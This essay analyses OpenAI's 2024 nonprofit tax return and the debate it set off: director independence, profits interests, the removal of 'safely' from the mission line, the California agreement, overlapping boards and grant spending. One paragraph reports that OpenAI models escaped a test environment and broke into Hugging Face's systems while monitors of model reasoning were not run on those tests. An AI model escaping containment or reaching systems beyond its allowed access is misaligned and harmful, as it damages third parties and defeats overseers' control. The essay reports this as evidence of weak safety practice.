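The table leaves out an estimated $120,042 in other compensation, such as benefits. Clark spent about a quarter of his 40-hour week on the nonprofit, which paid 7 percent of his salary. OpenAI wrote that it had used a "conservative estimate" of his time. The companies therefore seem to have slightly subsidized the nonprofit's administration.

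The salaries are modest for a company of OpenAI's size, but they exclude profits interests, which may be the most valuable part of the pay. Three people in the table held these interests in a related organization. A profits interest is a share in a company's future growth, so it would pay nothing if the company were sold at its current value on the day of the grant. OpenAI could therefore report a value of $0 at grant, even if the interests later became worth a great deal. The form requires filers to list the people who took part in such an arrangement and the amounts. OpenAI gave neither names nor later values, which is a clearer gap than the missing amounts in Schedule R.

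### Were eight of the nine directors independent?

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* set four conditions for calling a director independent:

1. The director does not work for pay as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or a related organization.
2. The director does not earn more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving on the board.
3. Neither the director nor a family member has dealings with the nonprofit that it must report in Schedule L, which covers transactions with insiders.
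4. Neither has dealings with a related organization that would be reportable if that organization had to file Schedule L.

Altman doesn't meet the first condition because he runs the companies and draws a salary from them. OpenAI didn't name the director it left out of its count, but it must have been Altman.

The other eight received $971,226 from related organizations. OpenAI reported that each worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for the companies, so the money looks like board fees. The second condition allows such fees if they are reasonable. A fee of $140,000 for five hours a week all year comes to about $540 an hour. In 2023 the outside directors received nothing.

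The return supports the third condition, because OpenAI answered "No" to every question about insider dealings that would have required it to file Schedule L. But those questions cover only dealings with the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check the fourth condition from the return. Schedule L also covers a director's outside company only if insiders or their relatives own more than 35 percent of it. A director who runs a major customer of OpenAI but owns only a small part of that customer could therefore still count as independent.

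The nonprofit tightened its own checks on conflicts of interest. As of 2023, its secretary gave directors and officers a yearly reminder of the conflict-of-interest policy. By the 2024 return, they had to complete an annual disclosure form, and the audit committee oversaw the policy.

The count of eight independent directors is therefore plausible under the IRS definition, although the return doesn't contain enough information to confirm it. The definition is less strict than the everyday meaning of independence, since it can count all eight as independent even though they received their fees from the group of companies they were supposed to oversee.

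## What critics drew from the return

The most repeated criticism of the 2024 return concerns the mission statement on its first page. In the 2023 return, OpenAI described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, it gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or money.

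### The mission line since 2016

The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statement in all nine returns. The table uses the wording he extracted in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026).

| Returns | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
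| 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | None | No |

OpenAI had cut the line before. In the 2018 return it dropped a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

Fortune brought the latest change to a wider audience, but with some errors. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" was in every earlier filing. OpenAI used that word only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, though every earlier mission statement referred to "safe" AI. The 2024 statement is therefore the first with no reference to safety. The headline's count is also wrong, since six wordings make five changes.

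Gioino also mistakenly called this the last return in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, probably confusing the nonprofit with the company it controls. The nonprofit kept its exemption and has since filed the 2025 return that Slashdot covered.

### Ebrahim's argument

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, made the fullest case against the new wording in February 2026. The argument of Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, runs roughly as follows:

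1. OpenAI removed "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its mission.
2. It did so while turning into a business more focused on profit.
3. The change signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of what it sells.
4. Neither the nonprofit's mission nor OpenAI Group's now mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

Ebrahim also points to a motive in the terms of OpenAI's late 2024 funding. Investors put in $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit company.

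He is right that OpenAI removed both phrases from the mission line, but it still wrote about safety elsewhere in the return. In the section on the year's accomplishments, it referred to AI "that safely benefits humanity" when describing the Safety and Security Committee. It also listed research on deliberative alignment, a method of training reasoning models on the text of written safety rules, and two papers on red teaming. Some of the safety language, such as the closing sentence about "safe, effective, and productive" AI, was repeated from the previous year's return. But the committee and the alignment research were new entries, and most of the grant money went to safety research.

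The timing is also as Ebrahim describes it, since Altman signed the return 20 days after the restructuring. But the new sentence reuses older wording. It matches the mission sentence in the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, except that the Charter adds a definition of AGI. It also matches the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out what the nonprofit is for. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quoted both documents in an open letter in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The group opposed OpenAI's plans and relied on this sentence as the promise that OpenAI was about to break, while Ebrahim treats the same words as a retreat.

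OpenAI could still have kept safety in its mission statement. The Charter's next sentence promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but OpenAI left that part out. It was also under no new pressure to match the Charter, because it had repeatedly filed returns with different wording since 2018.

OpenAI's own explanation leaves unclear why it made the edit. Gioino quotes the company as writing that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", it wrote. OpenAI seems to have been describing a change it made years earlier rather than the edit to its tax return, since the statement is in the past tense and closely follows the Charter, though Gioino links it to the restructuring.

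The argument is weakest where it infers OpenAI's priorities from the wording. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and raised billions of dollars through it, yet it kept "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in five more returns. If the phrase didn't restrain the company then, its removal is weak evidence of a change in priorities now. The phrase did have some value to critics, since Public Citizen quoted it in an earlier letter asking California to investigate whether the for-profit side had taken effective control of the nonprofit.

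OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. Ebrahim cites a report by the news outlet Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. A more serious case came after he wrote, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) found signs that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. In June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was not required, and the company did not run its monitors of model reasoning on those tests. This is evidence of poor safety practice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was putting profit first.

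### What binds OpenAI on safety

Willison wrote that the mission line has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. That is a reason to take the line seriously as evidence, but the form only asks the filer to "briefly describe" its mission. Editing a tax return doesn't amend OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and keeping "safely" on the form would probably not have created a duty that the certificate lacked.

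The agreement with California is more important. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the two sides defined the mission by reference to the certificate, not the tax return. They required OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit and to publish the Charter. They also agreed on specific safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
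- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

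Neither side can end the agreement alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court has jurisdiction over disputes about it. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in OpenAI Group's mission.

Ebrahim acknowledges the main safety terms but says that Bonta's announcement doesn't indicate whether he knew about the missing word. Bonta's office signed the agreement three weeks before Altman signed the return, and the agreement doesn't depend on the return's wording. Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

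On paper, these terms directly counter the claim that profit now ranks above safety. They also give the attorneys general something more specific to enforce than the old mission statement. The public has much less information, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, or its own definition of "safety and security".

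The rule also covers only safety decisions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission does not explicitly come first in other decisions where it might conflict with commercial interests, such as lobbying. The group added that the Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to building AGI, but that this promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if the company's own certificate included it.

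### Overlapping boards

Ebrahim's strongest point is about board oversight and has little to do with the mission line. When he wrote, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and he asked how they could oversee themselves. The 2024 return can't show this problem because it describes the structure before OpenAI Group and its board existed.

The agreement required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only there, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. The other nine must attend annual training on their duties to each board, but they can outvote the two. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI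 customers.

Some evidence suggests that the nonprofit does use its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. That partly answers Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony doesn't show how important the delays were. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff or had played any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

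### Does a 26 percent stake mean 26 percent control?

Ebrahim wrote that because the nonprofit held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, its board had in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. Gioino repeated the claim, putting the loss at 74 percent. But the nonprofit's control rests on a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, as Ebrahim notes later in the article. The nonprofit can also remove directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the company's mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote for directors.

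Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's equity before the restructuring at about 2 percent, based on reporting from 2023. If equity measured control, as the claim assumes, the nonprofit's control would have grown thirteenfold in October 2025, which is an odd result.

The nonprofit's control became narrower. It used to manage the companies through OpenAI GP and could in principle decide anything. It now appoints the company's directors and has a say over safety and certain major changes, but the company's board otherwise runs the business. Not For Private Gain called this "a significant downgrade".

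Other shareholders also gained some power over the board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit objects, they would need about 90 percent of the shares it doesn't own:

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.90

Microsoft held about 27 percent when the restructuring closed, so the other investors could not have reached two thirds without Microsoft. The nonprofit would also choose any replacement directors. A director who expects to anger nearly all the investors still has a reason to be careful.

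### Had the charity shrunk?

In the Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Beaty (2026) reported from the tax filings that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Beaty reported this drop alongside the gifts and grants in the 2024 return. Total expenses in 2024 were about 15 percent of the 2018 figure.

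The nonprofit's expenses in 2018 and 2024 covered different activities. In 2018 the nonprofit was still the research lab. By 2024 the companies did the research, and almost all of the nonprofit's spending went to grants. Its expenses were lowest in 2022, at $1.3 million, including $363,333 in grants. Its grantmaking then grew about twentyfold over the next two years.

OpenAI considers the companies' work part of the mission, so it lists that work among the nonprofit's accomplishments. The 2023 return included "over $15M of financial support" from the companies, in grants and credits for using OpenAI's models. That was more than five times what the nonprofit gave that year, though credits cost a company less than cash. Bret Taylor made a similar argument in court in 2026, testifying that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking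 organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that tax forms are poorly suited to judging how far OpenAI serves its mission. He said people tend to ask whether the wealth goes to charity, but whether the product serves humanity matters just as much. The fall in spending is real, but the return can't show whether the mission's work shrank or continued in the companies, because OpenAI gave no breakdown of what those companies spent on safety, free access or anything else.

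### Independence and the charitable assets

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, objects more to who runs the charity than to its size. Orson Aguilar, one of its leaders, asked whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the nonprofit and the company as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Both spoke to the Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The article mentions the 2024 grants total, but the critics base their objections on the restructuring and later grants, not on the return.

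The coalition wanted Bonta to have OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Ebrahim cites Health Net, which became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate nonprofit foundation, which held majority control. OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that many of the petitioners' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". After the restructuring, CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the nonprofit's independence but got no response, according to KPBS (2025).

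A foundation with no ties to OpenAI would be free of conflicts of interest. But unless it kept control of the company, as Health Net's foundation did, it would also have no committee able to stop a release.

Critics also doubt that the public will see enough of the money. Private foundations must normally pay out 5 percent of their assets a year. That rule doesn't apply to the nonprofit, but on a $130 billion stake it would require $6.5 billion a year. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the nonprofit's first large round of grants after the restructuring, $40.5 million in December 2025, "embarrassingly small". Taylor answers that the nonprofit's stake grows with the company, so commercial success will pay for more philanthropy.

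The coalition wants the nonprofit to diversify in case AI valuations fall. Selling shares would not by itself end the nonprofit's power to appoint the board, which comes from its Class N stock, but it would leave the nonprofit with fewer votes to protect its directors from removal by other shareholders. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, drew attention to this separation of control from ownership and called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public share offerings, to get involved.

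The nonprofit's right to more shares creates a further conflict, because it takes effect only if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better, and that it could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.
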